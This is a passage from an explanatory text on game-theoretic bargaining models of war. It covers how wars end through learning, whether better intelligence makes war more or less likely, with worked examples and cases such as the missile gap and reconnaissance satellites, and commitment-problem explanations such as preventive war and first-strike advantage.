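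In a note on the article, Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof. In the proof, a moderately strong B ended the war with an offer A would accept, while a very strong B made an outrageous offer and fought on. But A would infer from the acceptable offer that B was only moderately strong, and would then hold out for more. If a moderately strong B is patient enough, it does better by copying a very strong one. Slantchev's original equilibrium may therefore not exist when both sides are very patient, although the original result required patience. The correction describes another possibility, in which both kinds of B make offers they know A will refuse, and A then uses an offer of its own to find out which kind it faces. Learning through war is still possible in the model, but its timing may differ from that in the original proof.

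### Tests of whether wars end through learning

Slantchev tested several predictions of these models in *How initiators end their wars*, using 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991. One is that states that start wars do worse the longer the fighting lasts, since they tend to be the side that was too hopeful. The models also predict that greater uncertainty makes wars longer, and that what the two sides learn during the war affects the result more than what they knew before it. The statistical results supported these predictions. But a long war could also go badly for an attacker because the defender has had time to mobilize and find allies, even if nobody has learned anything.

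Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, studied individual battles instead of whole wars. He took 379 twentieth-century battles from a US Army data set and divided the wars into 35 pairs of opponents. He then examined how the chance that a battle was a pair's last depended on the number of days they had already spent in battle.

He compared two accounts of what states learn from battle. If the two sides mainly learn who would win a long war, each extra day of battle should make a settlement more likely. If they mainly learn about each other's resolve, the states that were bluffing should give up early, leaving only wars between opponents who both meant to fight. The chance of a war ending would then rise at first and fall later.

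The results were closer to the second account. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then fell for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than it had been at its first battle. The chance rose again only in the longest wars, and Ramsay suggests one side was probably exhausted by then. He also expected surprising victories to change leaders' minds. The most surprising results raised the chance of an ending from about 8 to 25 per cent, but the effect was not statistically significant.

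One of Ramsay's findings does suggest that leaders learn about strength. Wars were less likely to end the more battles the initiator had won, and more likely to end the more it had lost. An initiator that is winning has reason to think it can get more by continuing to fight.

The data mostly cover wars involving Western powers and Israel. They contain no naval battles, so they omit Tsushima, where Japan destroyed a Russian fleet during the Russo-Japanese War. The main pattern held when Ramsay left out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars. When he allowed for unmeasured differences between individual wars and decades, the curve kept its shape, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

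This last check matters because a mixture of different wars can produce a falling curve even if no single war becomes harder to settle. If half of all wars have a 30 per cent chance of ending each month and the other half have a 5 per cent chance, 17.5 per cent of wars end in the first month. After six months, most of the easily settled wars are over, and the monthly figure is about 8 per cent. The falling part of Ramsay's curve therefore does not rule out learning about strength within each war. Days of battle are also a rough measure of information. The two sides probably learn less from the hundredth day of a siege than from the first day on which one of them uses a new weapon.

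Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) found more support for the idea that wars end as fighting reveals information. He used new data on when each country lost soldiers in battle, covering all the interstate wars in a standard list. Settlement became more likely as fighting accumulated, and countries were more likely to make concessions after they began doing worse on the battlefield. A short burst of heavy fighting did not have this effect. When a war was going badly, settlement was also more likely under a new leader with no political ties to the one who had started it. This suggests that information alone is sometimes not enough to end a war, because the leader who chose it may have personal reasons to ignore the information or to keep fighting anyway.

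Ramsay and Weisiger studied different wars and measured fighting differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together, the results leave it unclear whether a long war usually becomes easier to settle as it continues.

Eric Min's work suggests that negotiations can be poor evidence that the two sides in a war have come to agree about their strength. *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of his book *Words of War*, describes his data on fighting and negotiating in more than ninety interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, including 1,708 battles. Another chapter, *Talking to Fight*, reports that outside pressure and battlefield trends together explain much of when states negotiate. A government may therefore agree to talk because other countries insist, or because it wants time to rearm. During the first truce of the 1948 Arab-Israeli War, Israel brought in weapons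 and trained soldiers, and it was much stronger when the fighting resumed.

In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter used case studies of more than twenty decisions about whether to continue or end a war, including decisions in the American Civil War, both world wars and the Korean War. Some fit the idea that governments adjust their demands as they learn from battle. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 to defend the South, tried to unite the country by force after its success at Inchon, and gave up that aim after China intervened and drove US troops back. In other cases, governments did not lower their demands after setbacks. Britain's prospects became much worse when France fell in 1940, but it still refused to seek terms from Germany. Reiter argues that fear of the enemy breaking a settlement can outweigh what a government learns from battle, and Hitler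 had already broken several agreements.

Reiter can follow what leaders knew and said month by month, which statistical studies cannot do. But he chose well-documented wars, most of them large, so his cases cannot show how common each pattern is.

### Why long wars continue

Powell thinks private information is a poor explanation of long wars. After years of fighting, each side has seen the other's weapons, tactics and willingness to accept losses. If they fought only because they disagreed about such things, they should have settled long before. By the end of 1915 everyone knew from the trenches what the First World War would be like, yet it continued for almost three more years. Ramsay thinks his results support the view that private information may explain the early part of a war but not why some wars last so long.

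One reply is that relative strength changes during a war, as new weapons and new allies give the two sides something else to disagree about. Between 1915 and 1918, armies introduced tanks, Russia left the war and the United States joined it. Germany's leaders could have learned a lot about France by 1917 and still misjudged how quickly American troops would arrive.

It is also easier to learn how well an army fights than how long a government will keep fighting. Soldiers reveal something about their training every day, but a government about to give up has good reason to hide it. In Slantchev's model, a side may also keep refusing reasonable offers to show that it is strong.

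These replies explain why some disagreement can survive, but not why it stays large enough to rule out a deal as the losses from further fighting grow. Powell's objection is therefore most convincing for long and very destructive wars in which the front hardly moves. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) similarly attributes the longest and deadliest wars mainly to commitment problems.

The war in Ukraine can support explanations based on either mistaken estimates or commitment problems. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the way it sent troops towards Kyiv suggested that it expected little resistance, and American officials had warned that the city might fall within days. The Russians withdrew from the area about five weeks later. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were meeting at the time, as one would expect if Russia had learned from the fighting that Ukraine was stronger than it had thought,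 but they reached no settlement, and the war continued for more than three years. Ukraine wanted guarantees against another invasion, which points to a commitment problem. Changes in Western aid and in both armies also repeatedly gave each government reason to hope that it would do better later. Russia's internal estimates remain secret, so historians can only infer its leaders' expectations from how Russia fought.

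## Whether better information makes war less likely

Two governments can learn each other's strength by fighting, but the same knowledge might have prevented the war if they had gained it beforehand through good intelligence. Whether intelligence would make war less likely depends on how accurate it is and who has it.

With *complete information*, both governments know each side's chance of winning and what war would cost each of them, and they can settle unless something else, such as a commitment problem, prevents it. Intelligence services never achieve this. A new agent or satellite usually gives a government a somewhat more accurate estimate, which is still sometimes wrong. The estimate is *one-sided* if the rival doesn't have it, and *shared* if both sides have it and each knows the other does.

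Complete information rules out war in the model, but steps towards it do not always lower the risk, even when governments reason perfectly.

### A more accurate estimate of a rival

In the earlier game, war costs each side 0.1, and A offers B either 0.6, which B always accepts, or 0.3, which only a weak B accepts. A makes the low offer, and so risks war, if it believes the probability that B is strong is 0.6 or less.

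Suppose that A's spies report whether B is strong or weak before A makes its offer. The report is correct with probability a, whichever type B is. At a = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at a = 1 it is always correct. The figures below are an illustration calculated from this game, not a published result.

Suppose A first believes that B is strong with probability 0.7. Without spies, A offers 0.6 and there is never a war. If the spies say that B is strong, A still offers 0.6. If they say that B is weak, Bayes' rule lowers A's probability that B is strong to

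0.7(1 − a) / [0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a].

This reaches 0.6 when a is about 0.61. If the spies are less accurate than that, A makes the same offer whatever they say. If they are more accurate, A offers 0.3 whenever they call B weak, and war follows if B is actually strong. The probability of war is then 0.7(1 − a). It jumps from zero to about 27 per cent once a passes 0.61, then falls to 14 per cent at 0.8 and zero at 1.

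If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the same spies make war less likely. Without them, A offers 0.3 and the chance of war is 50 per cent. Once the spies' accuracy, a, passes 0.6, A offers 0.6 whenever they call B strong. War then happens only if B is strong and the spies miss it. At a = 0.8, the chance of this is 10 per cent.

| Accuracy of A's spies | Chance of war if A starts at 0.7 | A's average result | Chance of war if A starts at 0.5 | A's average result |
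|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 0% | 0.400 | 50% | 0.450 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 0.421 | 15% | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.444 | 10% | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 0.467 | 5% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.490 | 0% | 0.550 |

A gains from its spies in both cases, so it has a reason to employ them even when they make war more likely. When A starts at 0.7, spies with an accuracy of 0.8 raise A's average result by 0.044 but reduce B's by 0.072, because a weak B that used to get 0.6 now usually gets 0.3. Together the two sides lose 0.028, which is the combined cost of war multiplied by the 14 per cent chance of it. When A starts at 0.5, the same spies leave both sides better off.

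Whether intelligence makes war more or less likely depends on what A would have done without it. If A overestimates its rival, it may keep the peace by being generous, and decent intelligence gives it the confidence to be less generous. If A was already risking war, it can use the intelligence to avoid some of the wars it would have blundered into.

It makes no difference in this game whether B knows what the spies said, because B already knows its own strength. But the result depends on A making a single final offer. If a strong B could prove the spies wrong, A might correct its mistake in time.

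### Published results

Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen, in a chapter of Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016), prove that the overall chance of war can also rise as intelligence about resolve improves. In their model, the two sides agree about who would win, and A is unsure only about B's resolve, represented by B's cost of war, which is equally likely to be low, medium or high. A receives intelligence pointing to one of these levels. If it is wrong, it is equally likely to point to either of the other two.

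Balsgaard considers three offers that A might have made without better intelligence. If A would have made an offer that every B accepts, more accurate intelligence must at some point raise the risk of war above zero, as in the example with the spies. If A would have made a middling offer, which only the most resolute B refuses, the risk also rises at some level of accuracy for almost any set of costs. If A would have made its harshest offer, which carries the highest risk the model allows, the risk can still rise at some point as better intelligence brings it down to zero.

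The rise in this last case can be very small. Suppose the odds are even, war costs A 0.1, and it costs B 0.02, 0.025 or 0.4. With useless intelligence, the chance of war is 67 per cent. By Balsgaard's formulas, it drops to 16 per cent when accuracy reaches 0.52 and to just under 3 per cent at 0.92. At that point it jumps to 4 per cent, because A now trusts a finding of medium costs enough to ask for slightly more. A government in this position should still want better intelligence for the sake of peace.

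Balsgaard explains that more accurate intelligence is wrong less often, but A also trusts it more, including when it is wrong. The accuracy of A's intelligence fully justifies this confidence, so the result does not depend on bias or wishful thinking.

These findings seem to contradict William Reed, who found in 2003 that less uncertainty always makes war less likely. Reed compared situations in which A's average estimate was the same and only the spread around it differed. This is a sensible way to compare a more uncertain crisis with a less uncertain one, but new intelligence in a single crisis usually changes A's average estimate as well as narrowing the spread, and A adjusts its demand in response.

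*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows what can happen when the average moves. B knows A's chance of winning, while A initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A then receives one piece of good or bad news, and the probability that it is good equals A's true chance of winning. The news could come from a skirmish, from spies, or from a war between others. Fey mentions European officers who went to watch the American Civil War, and the 1982 air battles over Lebanon, which observers took as evidence about American and Soviet aircraft.

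Let C be the combined cost of war. Without news, the chance of war is 1 − C. After bad news it is 1 − 4C², provided C is below one half. Bad news therefore makes war more likely if C is less than one quarter. For example, if war costs each side 0.1, A demands 0.9 without news and the chance of war is 80 per cent. Bad news lowers A's average estimate of its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3 and leaves A less uncertain about it. A cuts its demand to 0.7, but B is now likely to be strong enough to reject even that, and the chance of war rises to 84 per cent.

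Good news has the same effect when war is very costly, with C above three quarters and A's cost at least one quarter. In that case, A's demand is cautious before the news, and A raises it afterwards.

These are the risks after a particular piece of news. In the example, good news lowers the chance of war to 67 per cent. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average chance is about 76 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without news. Averaging Fey's formulas in the same way for other costs shows that a single piece of news lowers the overall risk for most costs, though not when C is above about 0.9. Bad news can make war more likely, but never by more than about six percentage points.

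More news does not remove the problem quickly. Fey proves that, for any number k of pieces of news, there are costs of war low enough that the news has a probability of at least k/(k + 1) of making war more likely than it would be without news. With nine pieces, that probability is at least 90 per cent. The increase in the chance of war is small, however, because at such low costs the chance without news is already close to 100 per cent. As k grows without limit, the chance of war falls to zero whatever the costs.

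Fey also finds that the effect survives if each battle changes the odds as well as revealing them, or if A can make an offer before the news arrives. In Fey's model, a weak B never accepts the early offer. Accepting would not hide its weakness, because A would infer that only a weak B accepts early and would ask for more.

In all these models A simply receives its information. In Philip Arena and Scott Wolford's *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), the uninformed state decides how much to spend on weapons and on intelligence, and its spending on intelligence determines how accurate its information is. According to Fey, the paper shows that a state may rationally choose a level of spying whose findings can make war more likely than it would be without spying. A government's willingness to pay for intelligence is therefore not evidence that the intelligence will make war less likely.

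### When one side learns something the other does not

In the models above, B knows its own strength from the start, but governments often have to find out how good their own forces are. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out in *Learning When to Fight* (2026) that Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, and that American administrations privately tried to gauge how much war would hurt them at home before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

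Suppose B has a new weapon that would give it a 0.8 chance of winning a war if it works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The weapon is equally likely to work or fail, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The chance of war depends on who knows whether the weapon works.

| Who knows whether it works | A's offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.45 | 0% |
| Only B, and A knows that B knows | 0.2 | 50% |
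| Both | 0.7 if it works, 0.2 if not | 0% |

If neither side knows whether B's weapon works, both put B's chance of winning at 0.55, and A offers B the 0.45 that B expects from war. If only B knows, A does better to offer 0.2 and risk war than to offer 0.7, and B fights if its weapon works. If both know, A offers 0.7 when the weapon works and 0.2 when it doesn't, and B accepts.

The shared estimate of 0.55 must be wrong, because B's true chance is either 0.8 or 0.3. The two sides still avoid war, because neither has reason to think the other knows better. Two governments can therefore settle based on a poor estimate if they both believe it, and a secret test that makes one of them better informed can destroy the settlement.

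Gibilisco and colleagues study what happens when A cannot tell whether B has run such a test. If A thinks B has not, it offers 0.45. B would then gain by testing secretly, because it could fight if the weapon worked and accept 0.45 if it did not. If A thinks B has tested, it offers 0.2, and B gains nothing by testing because it expects 0.45 whether it tests or not. So A cannot reliably predict whether B has tested. If the test costs B 0.01, B runs it about 62 per cent of the time, and A usually offers 0.2 but sometimes 0.45.

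The chance of war is then about 66 per cent, higher than if A knew for certain that B had tested. Some of these wars happen by accident, when A makes an offer that B would accept if it knew its weapon had failed, but B has not tested the weapon, still expects 0.45 from fighting, and refuses. If the test cost more than 0.125, B would not test and there would be no war.

In Gibilisco and colleagues' own model, B's strength can lie anywhere within a range. B always learns its strength if doing so takes little effort and never does if it takes a lot. The risk of war is highest in between, where A is unsure what B knows. Reducing the effort can therefore make war more or less likely, depending on how much was needed before.

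Some historical evidence suggests that it matters whether both sides can see a weapon perform. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery. According to the study, early uncertainty about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict, and later battles reduced it by bringing different states' beliefs into line. Unlike a secret test, a battle that others witness gives everyone much the same evidence.

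Some secrets, like Japan's war plan in 1904, lose their value once the enemy knows them. Erik Gartzke and Bryan Early, writing for the Lowy Institute, give the example of a spy who finds a hole in an enemy's defences. The spy's government is tempted to exploit the hole in an attack instead of mentioning it in negotiations. If everyone can see an advantage and the weaker side cannot quickly undo it, the weaker side will usually make concessions.

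In the 1991 Gulf War, one side had most of the information. France had been selling Iraq satellite pictures but stopped soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, this gave the United States a temporary monopoly on watching the battlefield from space. The Americans and their allies moved a large force west through the desert and attacked around the end of the main Iraqi defences. The satellite pictures helped the coalition win, but it could not have shown Iraq that particular advantage before the war without losing it.

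### Knowing one's own stakes

A government may also be unsure how much it cares about winning. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a contest in which two sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster outside their control occurs. The side that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster comes first, both get nothing. In the model, any ending before disaster counts as peace.

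Sorokin and Winter prove that peace becomes more likely if both sides come to know their own benefit from prevailing more accurately, without expecting more on average. Suppose prevailing is worth an extra 1 to each side on average. If each side knows little more than this average, the paper's equilibrium formula gives about a 67 per cent chance of peace. If each side is better informed, so that its estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance rises to about 79 per cent.

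A side that learns more about how much it stands to gain concedes sooner if the gain turns out to be small and holds out longer if it turns out to be large. The first effect is stronger because the contest ends once either side concedes, so better self-knowledge shortens the contest overall. Raising the stakes lengthens it, since both sides then hold out longer.

A small improvement in only one side's knowledge also makes peace more likely if the two sides start out alike, and its initial effect is half as large as when both improve. If the sides start out different, such an improvement can make peace less likely.

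This result looks more hopeful than Gibilisco and colleagues', but the two models describe different situations. Sorokin and Winter's players cannot make offers, so nobody gambles on a low one. Each side's benefit is also independent of the other's, whereas in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, anything B learns about its own military strength bears on A's prospects too. Sorokin and Winter's result gives a government reason to think hard, before a crisis, about what it wants, but it does not show that better intelligence about a rival's army would have the same effect.

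### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

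American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found little sign of these missiles, but they had not covered a great deal of the territory. The overflights stopped in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one of the planes down. The Central Intelligence Agency was already working on Corona, a satellite that took photographs in orbit and dropped the film back to Earth. The first 12 attempts failed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*, and the programme began to succeed in August 1960. The first successful film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

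In June 1961 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after analysts had studied more satellite film, the estimate was 10 to 25. The United States had more of these missiles than the Soviets did, and even the lower estimate was probably too high.

In the bargaining model's terms, the United States had given too much weight to the possibility that the Soviet Union was strong, and the Soviets had encouraged the mistake. Better information from satellite pictures let the Americans be firmer in disputes such as the one over Berlin. This was safe because the pictures were accurate. If the Soviets had hidden hundreds of missiles from the satellites, the same firmness could have been disastrous.

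At first only the Americans knew they had seen through the bluff. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made it public in a speech, saying that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. From then on the two governments had something close to a shared estimate of the nuclear balance, and Khrushchev could no longer expect to win concessions by claiming missiles he did not have.

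The effect of Gilpatric's speech on peace is hard to judge. Khrushchev had threatened to settle the status of Berlin on his own terms by the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline four days before the speech, so the speech cannot explain his retreat. The following year he secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the American lead. Correcting the estimate ended a bluff, but it may also have given the weaker side a reason to try to change the balance.

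In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which included reconnaissance satellites. Each government could then count the other's missile launchers without taking its word for the number.

### Satellites and serious disputes

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 to test whether reconnaissance satellites make conflict less likely. Militarized disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or its target had such satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

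"Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that satellites prevented many wars. High-casualty disputes are rare, so even a large percentage drop in their likelihood would mean few disputes prevented.

In their Lowy Institute article, Early and Gartzke write that the result holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France, India and Israel all had both nuclear weapons and reconnaissance satellites by 2010, and a general measure of national power may miss how much nuclear weapons deter attack. No state had a working reconnaissance satellite before 1960, so the years without any include the Korean War, and other changes after the 1950s could also have made large conflicts rarer.

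A government that expects an attack has more reason to build satellites, which would make states that own them look more prone to conflict. Early and Gartzke found less conflict despite this possible bias.

If satellites did reduce conflict, they may have done so by making surprise attacks harder, which is Early and Gartzke's main explanation, rather than by improving estimates of strength. An attacker that cannot surprise its target is less likely to win, so in the bargaining model satellites change p as well as what governments know about it. The target also has less reason to attack first out of fear. Both effects could make war less likely even if the two sides disagreed just as much about who would win a long war.

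Satellites have an advantage over spies as a source of shared estimates. A government that finds a spy can arrest him, but it cannot easily hide a large army from a satellite or destroy the satellite without risking a war. Each side can therefore admit that it is watching and show the other some of what it has seen. Companies began selling detailed satellite pictures around 2000, which gave many more governments access to them. In an article for Good Authority, Gartzke and Early report a limited test that suggests these pictures also reduce the risk of aggression, although their data cover only the first decade of sales.

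They wrote that article shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Satellite images had already shown the world the Russian troops along the border, and Gartzke and Early thought Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of how large an invasion Russia would need without surprise. After the invasion, they wrote for 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. Russia had made no secret of the threat, using it to press demands on Ukraine and NATO, and many observers thought it was a bluff.

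Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a single case, so it cannot refute the claim that better information usually makes war less likely. But it does show how much good satellite images can leave out. Governments could count the Russian tanks and still disagree about whether Putin would use them, and no image could show how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

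## Wars between states that agree about their strength

Better information cannot prevent a war between governments that already agree about each other's strength. The main explanation for such wars is the commitment problem, in which nobody could make one side keep a deal later. It is the leading alternative to explanations based on private information, and its standard models assume that neither side is hiding anything.

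### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In the usual account, a declining state attacks because it fears being attacked later. Fearon finds this account incomplete because the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, and could offer concessions now and in the future to avoid one.

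To see why concessions may not be enough, suppose that A and B divide the same prize in every period, forever. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both sides value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Having the whole prize forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

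A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 from the second period on. Both sides know this. Fearon's condition for war follows in four steps:

1. If B attacks immediately, it expects (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.
2. Once A is stronger, it demands the most that B will accept without fighting, which is x2 = p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every period.
3. The most A can offer B for waiting is the whole of the first period's prize, so waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ) to B.
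4. B attacks if step 1 gives more than step 3, which simplifies to

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.3, and war costs B the equivalent of one period's prize, so cB is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.01. If p2 is 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.42 and B attacks. If p2 is 0.33, it is −0.003 and B stays at peace.

| A's later chance of winning | A's later demand | B's best result from waiting | B's result from attacking now | Outcome |
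|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.43 | 6.13 | 6 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6 | War |

The war in the second row is as wasteful as any other. If A also loses 1 by fighting, A expects 2 from the war and B expects 6. A permanent division giving A 0.3 and B 0.7 would be worth 3 to A and 7 to B, so both would sign a treaty on those terms if someone could enforce it. But in the second period A could break the treaty and demand 0.9. B would accept, because by then it would expect no more from fighting than from accepting.

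B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting over any later increase in A's demands, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack early. But B would not want to carry out that threat once A raised its demands.

In this model, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept rather than an attack. Fearon applies this to the Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain hard with the oil-dependent United States, though it would not have invaded it.

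Fearon points out that preventive war happens partly because the two sides agree about their relative strength. If B wrongly believed that A's chance of winning would rise only to 0.33, it would accept A's concessions and stay at peace, but it would attack if it learned that the true figure was 0.8. Accurate information that both sides share can therefore cause a war, which could not happen in the models where private information was the only obstacle to peace.

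A rising state can sometimes avoid the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon suggests that European powers did this when they allowed one another "compensation". A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

### The advantage of striking first

States can also face a commitment problem when neither is rising, if the side that attacks first is more likely to win. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other's promise of peace, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and a man who has been shot cannot retaliate.

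Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps its chance if B does. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B only if A's share is no more than ps + cB. No division satisfies both when

pf − ps > cA + cB.

Suppose whichever side attacks wins with probability 0.7, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each side then prefers attacking to any settlement that gives it less than 0.6 of the prize, and no division can give both sides that much. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 0.55, each side would need 0.45, so peace could hold with either side's share anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. If attacking gave no advantage, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6.

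The condition applies only when attacking improves a state's chance of winning. If attacking merely costs less than defending, the bargaining range narrows but there is no commitment problem. New weapons might also make stalemate less likely and total victory or total defeat more likely. Fearon notes that this could discourage war between states that care mainly about survival.

Fearon doubts that the first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that attacking first was extremely valuable, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. The advantage more likely makes other obstacles to a settlement harder to overcome, because it narrows the range of workable deals. In July 1914 that range was so narrow that a few threatening moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

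### When power shifts faster than concessions can compensate

Powell shows that preventive wars and first strikes follow the same logic. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, so it faces a sudden loss of strength just as a declining state does. He had already found this logic in 2004 in models of coups, long civil wars and laws that politicians write to constrain their successors. In each, someone who is strong now expects to become weak and cannot rely on the other side's promises about how it will behave then.

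Powell's general condition compares how fast power shifts with how much the two sides would save by not fighting. Let V be the value of the whole prize for ever, and let MA and MB be what A and B could each secure by fighting now. Let MA′ be what A could secure by fighting in the next period. A can never credibly promise to take less than MA′ later, because it could fight instead. The most it can offer B today is therefore the whole of this period's prize plus δ(V − MA′). If B can get more than that by fighting, it will fight. Rearranged, this becomes

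δMA′ − MA > V − (MA + MB).

The left-hand side measures the growth in A's power, and the right-hand side is what peace would save. In the example where A's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8, V is 10, MA is 2, MB is 6 and MA′ is 7. A's power grows by 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3 and peace would save 10 − 2 − 6 = 2, so the states go to war.

If A's chance rose only to 0.5, the growth would be 1.6 and Powell's condition would not hold. B would still attack in Fearon's game, because A makes every demand in that game and keeps everything that later peace saves. If B made the later offers instead, it could keep 0.6 of the prize in each period, and waiting would be worth 6.4 to it. A different way of bargaining might therefore prevent a war that meets Fearon's condition but not Powell's. If the shift is large enough to meet Powell's condition, only outside enforcement would help.

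The incentive to attack also depends on whether war causes a one-time or a permanent loss. Fearon counts the loss once, so when both states are patient it becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits, which is why B attacks in the example even if A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.35. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good. A patient state then attacks only if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize and 50 points if it destroys a third. States that expect a ruinous war would therefore find a preventive attack worthwhile only if the shift were very large.

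Territory can be a source of strength, so a state that gives some up may be weaker in every later dispute. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon proved in 1996 that concessions of this kind do not lead to war if each small one changes the odds only slightly. The stronger side takes the land bit by bit, always leaving its rival just willing to accept. War requires a jump in the odds, which control of a mountain pass might bring. Powell calculates that the jump must again exceed about d/(1 − d), which few passes or rivers would produce.

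He also finds a version of the problem inside a single state. A ruling faction that would be more likely to keep power after winning a war than after a peaceful settlement may choose war even though the country as a whole would lose by it. The opposition would do better to promise the faction a generous share in return for peace, but nobody could make the opposition keep that promise once it took office.

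### Power shifts that may never come

In Fearon's and Powell's models, both sides know exactly when power will shift and by how much. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study new weapons that each side may acquire. In each period, a state's research may succeed or a trader may arrive with guns, so a state must decide whether to attack based on what it expects to happen.

Suppose, in a variant of Fearon's example, that A has a single chance to acquire a weapon that would raise its probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.8. B does better to attack if it thinks A is more than about 9 per cent likely to get the weapon. It therefore attacks if the likelihood is 20 per cent, even though A would have failed to get the weapon four times out of five. If the likelihood is 5 per cent, B waits, and one time in twenty A gets the weapon and B would have done better to attack.

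Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. They also qualify Fearon's claim that a declining state does not fear attack. In their model either side may be the next to gain a new weapon, so a state may rationally expect a war later and prefer to fight now.

Bas and Coe apply the model to the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. President Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but did nothing to stop it, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Some historians point to moral scruples or the American army's unpreparedness. Bas and Coe argue that Americans also expected the Soviets to take much longer, in which case a mistaken estimate helped keep the peace. In New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, by contrast, Maori tribes that had obtained muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes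 that had none. Bas and Coe see this partly as an effort to strike before those tribes could get muskets too, though the wish to exploit a temporary advantage would have led to many of the same attacks.

### Hidden weapons programmes

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from the point that states choose whether to shift power by building weapons. They argue that if everyone can see a weapons programme, a rival's threat of preventive war is enough to deter it, and there is peace. The danger comes when a state might complete the weapon before its rival notices.

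Suppose acquiring a weapon would shift 0.5 of the prize from B to A. The weapons programme would cost A 0.25, and B could prevent the acquisition by a war that would cost B 0.2. If B could see the programme, it would attack as soon as A began, so A would not begin.

Suppose B cannot see whether A is building the weapon. If A never built it, B would have no reason to attack, and A could then build it safely. If A always built it, B would always attack, and A would be wasting its money. The only stable result is for both sides to be unpredictable. B attacks half the time, which leaves A indifferent between building and not building, and A builds 40 per cent of the time, which leaves B indifferent about attacking. Therefore 60 per cent of B's attacks are on a state that has no programme.

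If B's losses from fighting were only 0.1, A would build 20 per cent of the time, and eight out of ten attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro's own model also shows, surprisingly, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. The game is both an information problem and a commitment problem, because war occurs only when there is both secrecy and a threatened shift in power.

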